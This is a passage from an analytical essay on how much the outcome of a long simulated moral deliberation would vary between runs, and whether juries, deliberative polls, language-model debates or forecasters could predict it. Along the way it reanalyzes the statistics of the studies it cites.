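Here mⱼ is the song's share of downloads in world j. If a song had 5% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another, that pair of worlds would contribute 4 percentage points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average of u over the 48 songs.

Some differences would arise even if nobody influenced anyone else. In the first experiment, participants in each influence world made about 830 downloads, or roughly 17 per song, so a few extra downloads could noticeably change a song's share. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and calculated the same measure for the halves.

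Outcomes differed more between the influence worlds than between the halves of the independent group. The effect was stronger in the second experiment, which made other people's choices harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of popularity. The independent group's most popular songs never did very badly in the influence worlds and its least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar participants, Salganik and colleagues concluded that this unpredictability is inherent in the process and that knowing more about the songs or the people could not eliminate it.

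A simple model shows how influence can have this effect. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two such urns will end up with the same majority color only half the time. After a few draws, the result is much easier to predict. If eight of the first ten balls drawn are red, the chance that red ends up in the majority is about 97%.

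Nothing about the urn favors red or black, whereas people do prefer some songs to others. In *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued that the better option usually wins in the end. He reanalyzed cases from earlier experiments where participants saw information that heavily favored an inferior option, and found that the better options gained ground in every experiment. He also ran a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle down, and the better option eventually dominated every time.

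If moral debate corrects itself in the same way, long runs will agree more often than short ones. But the correction would have to happen within fifty years, and participants would have to largely agree about which position looked better when they ignored popularity.

### Which party takes which side

Political opinions are closer to the subject of a value-idealization procedure than songs are. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 Americans, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar political and cultural issues, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies. Each of the two experiments had ten worlds. Participants in eight of them could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far, and participants in the other two could not.

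In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, influence more than doubled the gap between the parties. Macy and colleagues then compared every pair of influence worlds on every statement. The party more likely to agree differed in 49% of these comparisons, so knowing which party favored a statement in one world didn't help predict which would favor it in another.

They also write that on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. They were presumably counting only clear reversals. Eight worlds differ most when they split four against four, which puts 16 of the 28 pairs, or 57%, on opposite sides. If only 13 statements ever switched sides, the overall rate could not exceed 37%.

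The first few people to respond had a large effect. How the parties divided among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with how they divided among everyone who came later. How the parties divided without influence was a weaker predictor. Macy and colleagues give this second correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment had 2,310 participants and offered $100 for correctly predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen social influence, but people often predicted the opposite of what they had seen. The results without influence therefore predicted the outcomes better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). So in both experiments, a world's predictability depended on how strongly people responded to the statements themselves relative to how strongly they followed their party.

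Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and saw no sign of the self-correction that van de Rijt had found. They attribute the difference to what people could see. In the song market, each download of an unpopular song raised its count and made it slightly more attractive to the next person. In their own experiments, participants saw only which party was ahead, so someone who broke with their party usually didn't change what the next participant saw. They could not rule out that the worlds would have converged eventually.

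These results probably exaggerate how much the livestock verdict would vary. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had no firm opinion, whereas most people have already thought about eating meat. The parties can also swap sides without changing the overall vote. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy in one world, and the reverse is true in another, half the population supports it in both. However, one party's majority changed sides in 40% of the comparisons and both parties' majorities did in 20%, so the reversals were more than small changes in which party was keener.

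The detailed charter may differ more between runs than the verdict. When influence led the same people to support two unrelated statements in one world, those statements were often not linked in another. On average, the pattern of links in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the pattern in another. Two livestock runs could therefore both end in a ban but pair it with very different views on fishing, pets and compensation for farmers.

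Participants in these experiments did not exchange arguments. Discussion might weaken the influence of early movers, if good reasons persuade people more than popularity does, or it might strengthen that influence by adding social pressure. Macy and colleagues expected that discussion would have strengthened it.

### Repeated deliberation among language models

Researchers can restart a debate between language models from the same point as often as they like. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language-model agents debate for 20 rounds. Each committee had to choose between three options in one of 12 policy scenarios.

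For part of the study, the researchers ran the models on their own hardware and removed every source of randomness, so that exact reruns gave identical results. They then gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario, all with the same facts and options: the original, ten rewordings and nine versions that changed only the formatting. The committees' preferences still diverged as the debate went on, and the final recommendation often changed. When each agent gave one independent judgement instead of debating, small changes in wording often had less effect on the decision.

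Fixing the random seed of the livestock simulation would therefore guarantee that exact reruns agreed, but the government still would not know whether a trivial change to the question's wording would reverse the verdict.

With commercial models, Shimao and colleagues could not control every source of randomness. Repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model choose its most likely next word every time. They measured how quickly the committees' average preferences moved apart between rounds 3 and 20. In one scenario, the fitted rates imply that the differences grew by these factors:

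- One model, with no assigned roles: 1.5
- One model, with a different role for each agent: 2.5
- A mixture of models, with no assigned roles: 5.0
- A mixture of models, with assigned roles: 2.4

A difference can grow fivefold and still be too small to change a decision, so we can't tell from these factors how often two committees would disagree. Judging by them, though, a debate's design seems to affect how much its outcome varies. Letting agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen slowed the drift in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. But limiting memory this way would not suit a value-idealization procedure, because people who forget most of what they have heard are not reflecting under better conditions.

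We have to look at a simpler task to find a rate of disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents judged whether artificial data showed that financial returns were predictable. Each agent analyzed the same data three times. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 45% of the samples with no effect and 15% of those with a small one. Two of its runs would therefore disagree about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

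These agents did not debate with anyone, and their question had a correct answer. Runs of a fifty-year moral debate could easily disagree more often, although a large group would average out some of the variation between individuals.

The most direct test with people would be to draw several panels at random from one population and give them the same question, briefing and time to deliberate. If 80% of panels would support a ban, eight panels would all reach the same verdict about 17% of the time. If 95% would support it, all eight would agree about 66% of the time. Agreement among eight panels would therefore be good evidence against wide variation, but would not show that a ninth was certain to agree.

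### When a forecast tells people more than a run

If 80% of runs end in a ban, a forecaster who knows this and always predicts a ban will be right 80% of the time. Someone who instead predicts that the next run will end the same way as a previous one will be right only 68% of the time.

The Brier score extends this comparison to forecasts that state a probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of a ban scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if there is a ban, and 0.8², or 0.64, if there isn't.

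If p is the true share of runs that end in a ban and f is the forecast, the average score is:

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the variation between runs, and the second is the forecaster's own error. With p at 80%, the first term is 0.16, so no forecaster can expect a better score than that without some way to tell in advance which runs will be the exceptions. Different ways of predicting the next run have these average scores:

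- Saying 80%: 0.16
- Saying 60%: 0.20
- Being certain of a ban: 0.20
- Saying 50%: 0.25
- Being certain that the next run will match the last one: 0.32

Treating one run as the final answer is therefore worse than admitting complete ignorance. It is better to treat the run as a small piece of evidence, as Laplace's rule of succession does by adding one imaginary run of each kind. The forecast probability of a ban is then two-thirds after one run in favor of a ban and one-third after one run against. This improves the average score to about 0.22. But anyone who could forecast the true share of runs favoring a ban to within 24 percentage points, without any runs, would do better.

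The government could also estimate the share by running the simulation many times. To be 95% confident of coming within a margin d, the number of runs it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If p is 80%, a margin of ten points would take about 62 runs, which would cost 31 units at the earlier price of 0.5 units each. A margin of five points would take about 246 runs and cost 123 units, more than the 100 units the government would lose by acting on a wrong verdict.

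According to premise 3 of the dilemma, a reliable forecast makes the run redundant because it already contains what the run would reveal. When outcomes vary, a good forecast of their distribution also shows how often the verdict would have gone the other way, which no single run can reveal. A government that had run the simulation only once would therefore still need the forecast to learn where reflection tends to lead, and if it already knew the distribution, a single run would add nothing on that question.

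The word "reliable" also has to change its meaning. The earlier calculations were for a forecaster who predicts completed runs correctly 99% or 99.9% of the time. Nobody could do that for a procedure whose runs split 80 to 20, so a forecaster who is wrong about one run in five may be as good as possible. A single run that ends without a ban does not refute a forecast that a ban is 80% likely. To test such forecasters, we would have to check whether, over many predictions, events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

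The government could redefine the procedure so that its results vary less, for example by running the simulation nine times and adopting the majority verdict. If 80% of single runs end in a ban, the majority of nine will support one about 98% of the time, and two executions of the new procedure will agree about 96% of the time. Each execution takes 4.5 units instead of 0.5. Repetition helps least when single runs are almost evenly split. If only 55% of them end in a ban, the majority of nine will support one about 62% of the time, and two executions will agree only 53% of the time.

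A completed run still provides a detailed charter, unlike a forecast of the verdict. But if each of the 200 provisions came out the same way in 99% of runs, independently of the others, two runs would produce identical charters only about 2% of the time. The government could use one run's charter as a workable draft, but it would be wrong to present it as the only set of rules that reflection leads to.

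People who agreed beforehand to accept the result of a single run may still be bound by it, but only if they knew that the result would depend partly on chance. If the farmer consented because he thought the simulation would discover what careful reflection shows, and later learned that one run in five would have let him keep his herd, he could reasonably object that nobody had told him the result could vary between runs.

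## Do short, small or simulated deliberations predict longer ones?

A government that can't afford dozens of full runs could try to forecast their results by convening twelve citizens for a weekend, stopping the simulation after one year instead of fifty, or asking a language model how the debate would go. Nobody can check these forecasts against a completed fifty-year run, but researchers have compared early, quick or simulated judgements with slower ones among jurors, voters and AI systems.

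### What a cheap forecast has to beat

A forecast from a short, small or simulated deliberation is informative only if it is better than the best guess available without it, so it can be right most of the time and still be useless. Suppose the government has many questions like the livestock one, and 70% of runs end in a ban. Someone who predicts a ban every time will be right 70% of the time without looking at any of the questions.

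Meteorologists measure this with a skill score. If B is the average Brier score of the forecasts and B₀ is the average score of the best guess available without them, then:

skill = 1 − B/B₀

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who matches the baseline has a skill of zero, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

In the example, saying 70% every time gives a B₀ of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Suppose a weekend panel discusses each question first. Half the panels strongly favor a ban, and 90% of the full runs on those questions end in one. The other panels are divided, and 50% of the full runs on those questions end in a ban. A forecaster who says 90% after the first kind of panel and 50% after the second scores 0.09 and 0.25 respectively, for an average of 0.17. Her skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 19%.

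If she had to give yes-or-no answers, the panels would not make her more accurate. She would be right 90% of the time after a strong panel and 50% of the time after a divided one, which averages to the same 70% she would get without them. The panels only help her learn which of her forecasts deserve confidence.

The right baseline depends on what the forecaster is predicting. For the share of people opposed to raising animals for food, it is usually the result of today's opinion poll. A language model's prediction of the share in year fifty has to be more accurate than the assumption that today's share will not change.

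### The first ballot in a jury room

For their 1966 book *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel tested whether a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict it reaches after deliberating. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had divided on its first ballot, then compared that with the final verdict. The side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and described this result as one of the most robust in the field.

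Kalven and Zeisel's results by number of first-ballot votes to convict were:

- None: all 26 juries acquitted
- One to five: 91% of 41 juries acquitted, 2% convicted and 7% could not agree
- Six: five juries convicted and five acquitted
- Seven to eleven: 86% of 105 juries convicted, 5% acquitted and 9% could not agree
- Twelve: all 43 juries convicted

The headline figure includes 69 juries that agreed from the start. Among juries that began with a majority and at least one dissenter, the majority won about 87% of the time.

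The first ballot still predicts the verdict much better than guessing. About 62% of the 225 juries convicted, so always predicting a conviction would have been right that often. A forecaster who knew the first ballot and the rates above would have a skill of about 69% at predicting whether a jury would convict, or 56% excluding unanimous first ballots. Both figures are slightly too high, because the rates were tested on the same trials they came from. When the first ballot was evenly split, it didn't help predict the verdict.

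The base rate varies between courts and periods. In the felony cases described in the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*, 71% of jury trials ended in conviction, so a forecast would have to be more accurate to beat always guessing "guilty".

The direction of the first majority, as well as its size, helps predict the verdict. In a 2003 study of hung juries, Valerie Hans and colleagues found that 11 of 89 juries with a strong first majority for conviction acquitted, while only 3 of 71 with a strong first majority for acquittal convicted. In mock-jury experiments, evenly divided groups also tend to acquit. Jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before they convict, which gives those who favor acquittal an advantage. A forecaster would need to know whether the livestock debate had a similar rule, such as a presumption in favor of existing law.

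Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation usually does little to change the result. They compared it to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture" (quoted in *A Jury of One*). *Jury Research in America* likewise reports that most jurors do not change their opinions in the jury room.

However, jurors cast their first ballot after hearing all the evidence, and they may have influenced one another before anyone counted votes. That ballot is comparable to a poll taken late in the livestock simulation, when the participants had heard nearly every argument. A poll on the first day is more like asking jurors for their verdict before the trial.

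Kalven and Zeisel also asked judges what verdict they would have reached in about 3,500 jury trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, so a judge who had sat through the same trial predicted the verdict less accurately than the jurors' own first ballot did.

Most trials are about what happened, but some juries must also decide what someone deserves. In *War and Peace in the Jury Room*, Sundby (2011) used interviews with American jurors who had chosen between a death sentence and a lesser punishment. He examined how first ballots related to the final sentence and how majorities persuaded the remaining jurors to change their votes. Those juries had to be unanimous, so the majority had a reason to keep pressing the holdouts. In the livestock simulation, which used a majority vote, dissenters could be outvoted, so an early majority would have less need to persuade them.

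### How far opinions move in a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to show what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts, usually over a weekend, and then answer the questionnaire again. Predicting their final answers from their first ones is harder than predicting a verdict from a jury's first ballot, because participants get much of the information after the first questionnaire.

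Opinions sometimes change a lot during deliberation. In a series of deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of people willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. A forecast based on the opening polls would have correctly predicted a majority but underestimated its size by 32 points.

In the 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, 36.6% of respondents to the opening survey favored resuming construction, 27.6% opposed it and 35.8% were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to resume. A forecaster who assumed that the undecided people would split in the same proportions as everyone else would have predicted 36.6 / (36.6 + 27.6), or 57%, which is 2.5 points too low. Although it is easy to find a rule that fits one poll after the result is known, this simple calculation came close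 to an outcome that Jang and colleagues could not reproduce with simulations built from the same survey's records.

In a study published in 2022, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested whether discussion pushes a group further towards the side it already favors, as some psychologists expect. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, taken from 21 deliberative polls, they found no strong or regular movement towards the nearer extreme, and if anything a faint tendency towards moderation. A forecaster who saw only a group's opening average would therefore have had little basis for predicting which way it would move.

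Luskin and his co-authors describe the ideal as the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to how the output of a value-idealization procedure is defined. A weekend-long deliberative poll can move people only part of the way there. Someone who used one to forecast the opinions people would finally reach would have to assume that further deliberation would keep moving opinions in the same direction.

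### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a large number of quick human judgements could help to predict careful ones. Careful judgements are expensive to collect, and the researchers wanted a cheaper way to train AI systems on careful human thinking.

Volunteers performed two tasks. In one, they judged whether a quantity, such as the weight of a blue whale, was below a given figure. They stated a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had another three minutes to reach a final answer. In the other task, they judged whether political claims were true, and had up to eight minutes in total to search online. The algorithms had to predict a given person's final probability.

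Guessing 50% every time produced an average squared error of 0.138 on the estimation task and 0.137 on the political one. The best algorithm lowered these to 0.098 and 0.123, reductions of 29% and 10%. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgements during training, to imitate a project that collected mostly quick ones, the algorithm's reductions shrank to 17% and 7%.

These gains are small, and 50% is an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test would measure how much an algorithm improves on copying the person's own quick answer. The best algorithm pooled other people's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or who was answering it, so it could not have forecast anything that nobody had yet considered.

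Evans and colleagues blamed their data for much of the difficulty. The slow answers, given after a few extra minutes, were too similar to the quick ones. Most people answered too few questions for the researchers to distinguish real differences between people from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms also had little chance to learn which kinds were hard. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, now lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

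In one comparison, they tested predictions that assumed people would be fully confident of the correct answer to every question. The error on the estimation task was 0.216, much worse than guessing 50%. Similarly, a moral forecaster who knew the truth about livestock farming would still need to know how close people would get to it.

### Predicting moral change from old books

Historical evidence covers much longer periods. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed to help AI systems avoid locking in the moral mistakes of their own time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained language models on each century's writing to stand in for the people of that period. They then used a questionnaire to represent each model's moral outlook as 19 numbers.

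In their prediction test, an AI system sees the preferences of one century after another and tries to match the values of later ones. It earns points for how closely its profile resembles theirs, up to a maximum of 45. The simplest method just follows the values of the current century. The others try to extrapolate the trend. Qiu and colleagues combined each method with two standard ways of training a model on preferences: RLHF, which first trains a separate model to score answers, and DPO, which skips that step. These are the best scores for each combination:

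| Method | With DPO | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Extrapolate one century ahead | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Extrapolate two centuries ahead | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The highest score came from a method that does not predict change. If we use that method as the baseline and count each score's shortfall from 45 as error, the two extrapolations with DPO have a skill of −3% and −12%. Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but some RLHF training damaged the models so badly that they could not answer meaningfully, and those rounds scored zero. Qiu and colleagues suggest that extrapolating two centuries ahead did well partly because it avoided such breakdowns, which does not require predicting moral change.

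The extrapolation formula may also be too crude. It records each preference between two answers as +1 or −1. To look one century ahead, it doubles the latest value and subtracts the one before. If a preference has just changed from −1 to +1, the result is +3, and if it has stayed at +1, the result is +1. One century ahead, the method can therefore emphasize a recent change but never predict a new one. To look two centuries ahead, the formula combines the last three values with weights of 3, −8 and 6, from oldest to newest. If a society rejects slavery and still rejects it a century later, its preference goes from −1 to +1 and stays there. The formula then gives −3 − 8 + 6 = −5, which predicts that the society will return to accepting slavery.

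Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and acknowledge that the models can reflect historical values only to a limited extent. They built the models from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the 13th-century version had been exposed to later ideas. They also point out that numerical trends cannot be used to predict new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much past moral progress.

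Models trained only on old text have not been exposed to later ideas. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses a model trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1930. It asks people today to predict the model's moral verdicts on 12 questions and its reasons for them. This tests whether people can predict past views, but researchers could use the same model to test whether someone could have forecast later moral changes from what was written before 1930.

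In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how groups in China and the United States would answer the World Values Survey about six years after its previous round. Their methods improved on a basic language model by up to 31% on questions from the training data and 34% on new ones.

Those gains don't show that the system can forecast changes in values. It should also have to beat a rule that repeats each group's last answer. That rule could be hard to beat, because Pi and colleagues recorded only the most common answer in each group, so a fall in support from 80% to 55% would count as no change. Their more advanced method also used major events between the two rounds. To predict American answers in 2017 from those in 2011, it could use events up to 2016, which no forecaster in 2011 could have known about.

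Values in the past changed through war, migration, new technology and economic pressure, as well as argument. Even a forecaster with a perfect record on historical data would only have learned how societies drift, which might be quite different from how people would change if they had better information and more time to think.

### Simulated debates that need no debaters

Simulated groups can debate any question in minutes, so they are an attractive substitute for real panels. Jang and colleagues tested simulated debate with six language-model agents, three on each side of a policy question, over three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and they responded to one another more as the debate went on.

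The researchers then repeated the exercise but showed each agent only its own earlier remarks. With five of the six models, the rooms ended with almost the same balance of opinion as before. With the main model, agents that answered the question again without any discussion changed 16% of their answers. When agents began by restating their position in a single line, far fewer changed sides.

The government could therefore forecast these debates easily and quite accurately by skipping the discussion and letting each agent talk to itself. But the forecast would succeed because the agents hardly influenced one another, which is a reason to distrust the simulation as a model of people who do influence one another.

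The starting positions didn't matter much either. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly divided all finished close together. This convergence probably reflects the language model's own leanings more than the strength of the arguments, so it may not be the kind that a value-idealization procedure is meant to produce. On five of the seven questions, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of the rooms' final positions, and the rooms finished on the side that most agents had chosen in a private survey beforehand.

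Other language models graded the quality of the debates on justification, respect and responsiveness. Debates where nobody changed their mind scored about as well as the rest, or better. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments and perspectives rather than to predict what a real public would conclude.

### Predicting a model's conclusion from its first reply

If the procedure is an AI's estimate, the deliberation may be one model reasoning at length. A forecaster could try to predict the model's conclusion from the first few lines of its reasoning.

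He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how far this is possible. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly the reasoner believed a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted this equation across many questions:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M is zero for a reasoner who follows van Fraassen's reflection principle. A positive M means that a model inclined to accept a claim tends to become more so, relative to a model that starts out doubtful.

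In tests where models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step on questions about future events and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. If two beliefs about one of the forum opinions start 40 points apart, the equation predicts a gap of about 44 points after one step. The gap could grow further over a long chain of reasoning.

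A model's first reply contains some information about where its reasoning will go, and more when the subject involves values. He and colleagues did not measure how often the first answer survives to the end, so their score can't be turned into a success rate. They tested models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may behave differently.

Predictability is also not a sign of good reasoning. On questions about future events, setups with larger scores tended to produce less accurate forecasts. If a model's deliberation mostly adds support for its initial position, a preview of its conclusion will be reliable, but the deliberation will add little, which is a reason to doubt the procedure itself.

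### AI forecasters and questions that resolve soon

General forecasting skill might help where these special methods fail. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its ForecastBench test had an average Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, and newer models may already have done so.

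Those scores come from questions about elections, prices, conflicts and similar events, most of which resolve within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. They also have base rates from many earlier elections and price changes. Forecasters of a fifty-year moral debate would have neither advantage. Even if an AI forecast next year's opinion polls on meat eating very well, we would not know whether its forecast for year fifty was any better than using today's poll as the prediction.

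### From a weekend to fifty years

Suppose researchers held panels on many questions and found that the share opposed after one week correlated at 0.9 with the share opposed after two weeks. Fifty years is a little over eleven doublings of one week. If the correlation fell by the same factor with each doubling, the one-week share would correlate with the fifty-year share at 0.9 to the power of 11.35, or about 0.30. When forecasts of a share are scored by squared error, their skill is the square of the correlation, here about 9%. If the correlation were 0.98 per doubling, the skill would be about 63%. So a small difference in the correlation between one-week and two-week results could determine whether a one-week panel is useful or nearly worthless for forecasting the result after fifty years.

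The correlation might fall more slowly than this. On some questions, something may keep pushing people the same way, such as strong evidence that a practice causes pain for little benefit. The way people lean early on those questions would still help predict their views decades later.

The number of people who switch sides during a short run can also be better evidence than its final vote. In the earlier model, where 3% of supporters and 1% of opponents switch sides each year, the opposed share rises from 30% to only 31.8% in the first year. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could easily miss a change that small. But if the government followed the same 1,000 people, it would expect to see about 21 supporters become opponents and 3 opponents become supporters. If chance made each rate look less favorable to a ban by one standard error, the government would estimate them at about 2.4% and 1.6%,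 and would still forecast that 56% would be opposed after fifty years.

This is probably the most promising use of a shortened run, but it works only if people keep switching at the same rates. The participants most open to persuasion may change their minds early, leaving people who rarely switch. A new argument could also reverse the direction of switching years after the study ended.

The evidence is even weaker for the detailed charter. Jurors choose between a few verdicts, deliberative polls report the share of participants who hold each view, and the volunteers in Evans's study gave a single probability. None of these comparisons shows that a short or simulated debate can predict 200 connected provisions. A simulated debate might identify which provisions people will argue about, such as whether a ban should cover fish, without telling the government much about how those arguments will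 end.

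## Do cheap forecasts err in a consistent direction?

A weekend panel or a language model might get the livestock vote wrong by chance, or it might make the same mistake every time. Because each forecast is cheap, the government can pay for more of them to reduce chance errors, but this won't correct a mistake that they all share.

### Noise and bias

Suppose that 54% of participants would oppose raising animals for food at the end of a full run. A cheap method of forecasting that share comes out 8 points too low on average, and individual forecasts scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 8 points are bias and the scatter is noise. If b is the bias, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the noise in each forecast is independent, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of:

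b² + σ²/n

Taking the square root gives the typical error in points:

- One forecast: 12.8
- Ten forecasts: 8.6
- 100 forecasts: 8.1
- 10,000 forecasts: 8.0

The average settles on 46%, so buying more forecasts makes the government more confident in the wrong verdict. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single forecast has about a 34% chance of landing above 50% and predicting the right verdict by luck. For the average of 100 forecasts, that chance is about 3 in 100,000.

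Forecasts of the same kind can share a bias, so their agreement is no evidence that they are unbiased. For example, a ban on simulating anyone who might be conscious could skew every simulation in the same direction. A forecaster who knew the size and direction of a bias could subtract it. Psychologists and economists have long suspected a bias towards whatever people want at present.

### Projection bias

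Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argued that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. One of their examples is a 1998 experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week's time. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The workers also made the choice at one of those two times. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack:

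| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers who expected to be full chose fewer unhealthy snacks than those who expected to be hungry, so they correctly predicted that being full would make them want such snacks less. But they still chose more of them than workers who were already full, so they underestimated the effect. Everyone in the experiment had been hungry and full thousands of times, so inexperience can't explain the error.

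Loewenstein and colleagues describe the bias with a single number, α:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility judged by present tastes

If α is 0, people predict their tastes correctly, and if it is 1, they expect no change. If we treat the snack percentages as utilities, which is only a rough approximation, α is about 0.31 for the hungry workers and 0.42 for the full ones.

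The same thing happens when people predict the tastes of others. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie nearly halfway between the truth and the guesser's own price, even though the experimenters paid for accuracy. The guessers' position is closer to that of someone forecasting a run, who has to predict what people will think in circumstances the forecaster has never been in.

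Suppose 30% of participants oppose raising animals for food today and 69% would after fifty years. With an α of 0.4, a forecaster would predict 0.6 × 69 + 0.4 × 30, or about 53%. This forecast is about 16 points too low, but it correctly predicts that a majority would be opposed. If α is above about 0.49, the forecast falls below 50% and gets the majority position wrong too.

If this were the only error, it would be easy to correct, because the true change would always be larger than the predicted one. A forecaster who expected the share to rise from 30% to 53% could conclude that it would rise further. But nobody has measured α for moral views that change over decades. Loewenstein and colleagues also mention a possible exception to the rule that people get the direction right. People expect to get used to noise, but they tend to find it more irritating over time.

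People who judge the future by their present tastes can also overestimate how much their feelings will change. In a study of patients waiting for a kidney transplant, those who received one had predicted a better quality of life than they reported a year later, while those still without one had predicted a worse quality of life than they reported. Both groups seem to have underestimated how much they would adapt. Similarly, someone who eats meat every day may overestimate how much he would miss it. Prompting people to think carefully about adaptation may reduce this error, since it brought healthy people's predictions about life with a serious illness closer to patients' own reports.

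### The end-of-history illusion

Appetites and coffee mugs are very different from moral values. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested whether people also underestimate changes in their values. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a French television program about happiness.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. Each person also rated them either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, how much 28-year-olds expected to change by 38 with how much 38-year-olds thought they had changed since 28. People expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

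Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern for personality and for preferences such as favorite food and best friend. They also asked 170 people how much they would pay for a concert ticket. The average answer was $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, and $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their past selves. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions might be accurate. The researchers had partly anticipated this by comparing their personality results with a separate survey that measured the same Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, personality scored 0.52 as measured, 0.51 as remembered and 0.65 as predicted. People therefore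 remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers made no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects her score to change by 15 points over the next ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Asked to predict her future score, she should say 50, the average of 35 and 65. The researchers would record this as a prediction of no change, although she expects to change.

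The questions about preferences have the same flaw, as Berreby pointed out in an article on Ellenberg's criticism. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of changing each of five favorites. The best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, yet she should expect 1.5 changes and has an 83% chance of at least one. When readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the data, the illusion largely disappeared in the data sets that allowed a proper test.

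This criticism also applies to the comparison with actual personality change. Even an unbiased best guess leaves out changes that nobody could foresee, so it will resemble the present more closely than the real future does. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem in one follow-up by asking 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. People still expected less change than those ten years older remembered. But that result depends on memory and on what people mean by "changed as a person".

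Later researchers used surveys that followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 American adults. On average, participants rated their lives at 7.98 out of 10 and expected 8.20 in ten years, but about nine years later their average rating was 7.94. 36% of people expected too little change, 26% expected too much and 38% were accurate. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people (64%) were accurate or expected too much change, but even more (74%) were accurate or expected too little.

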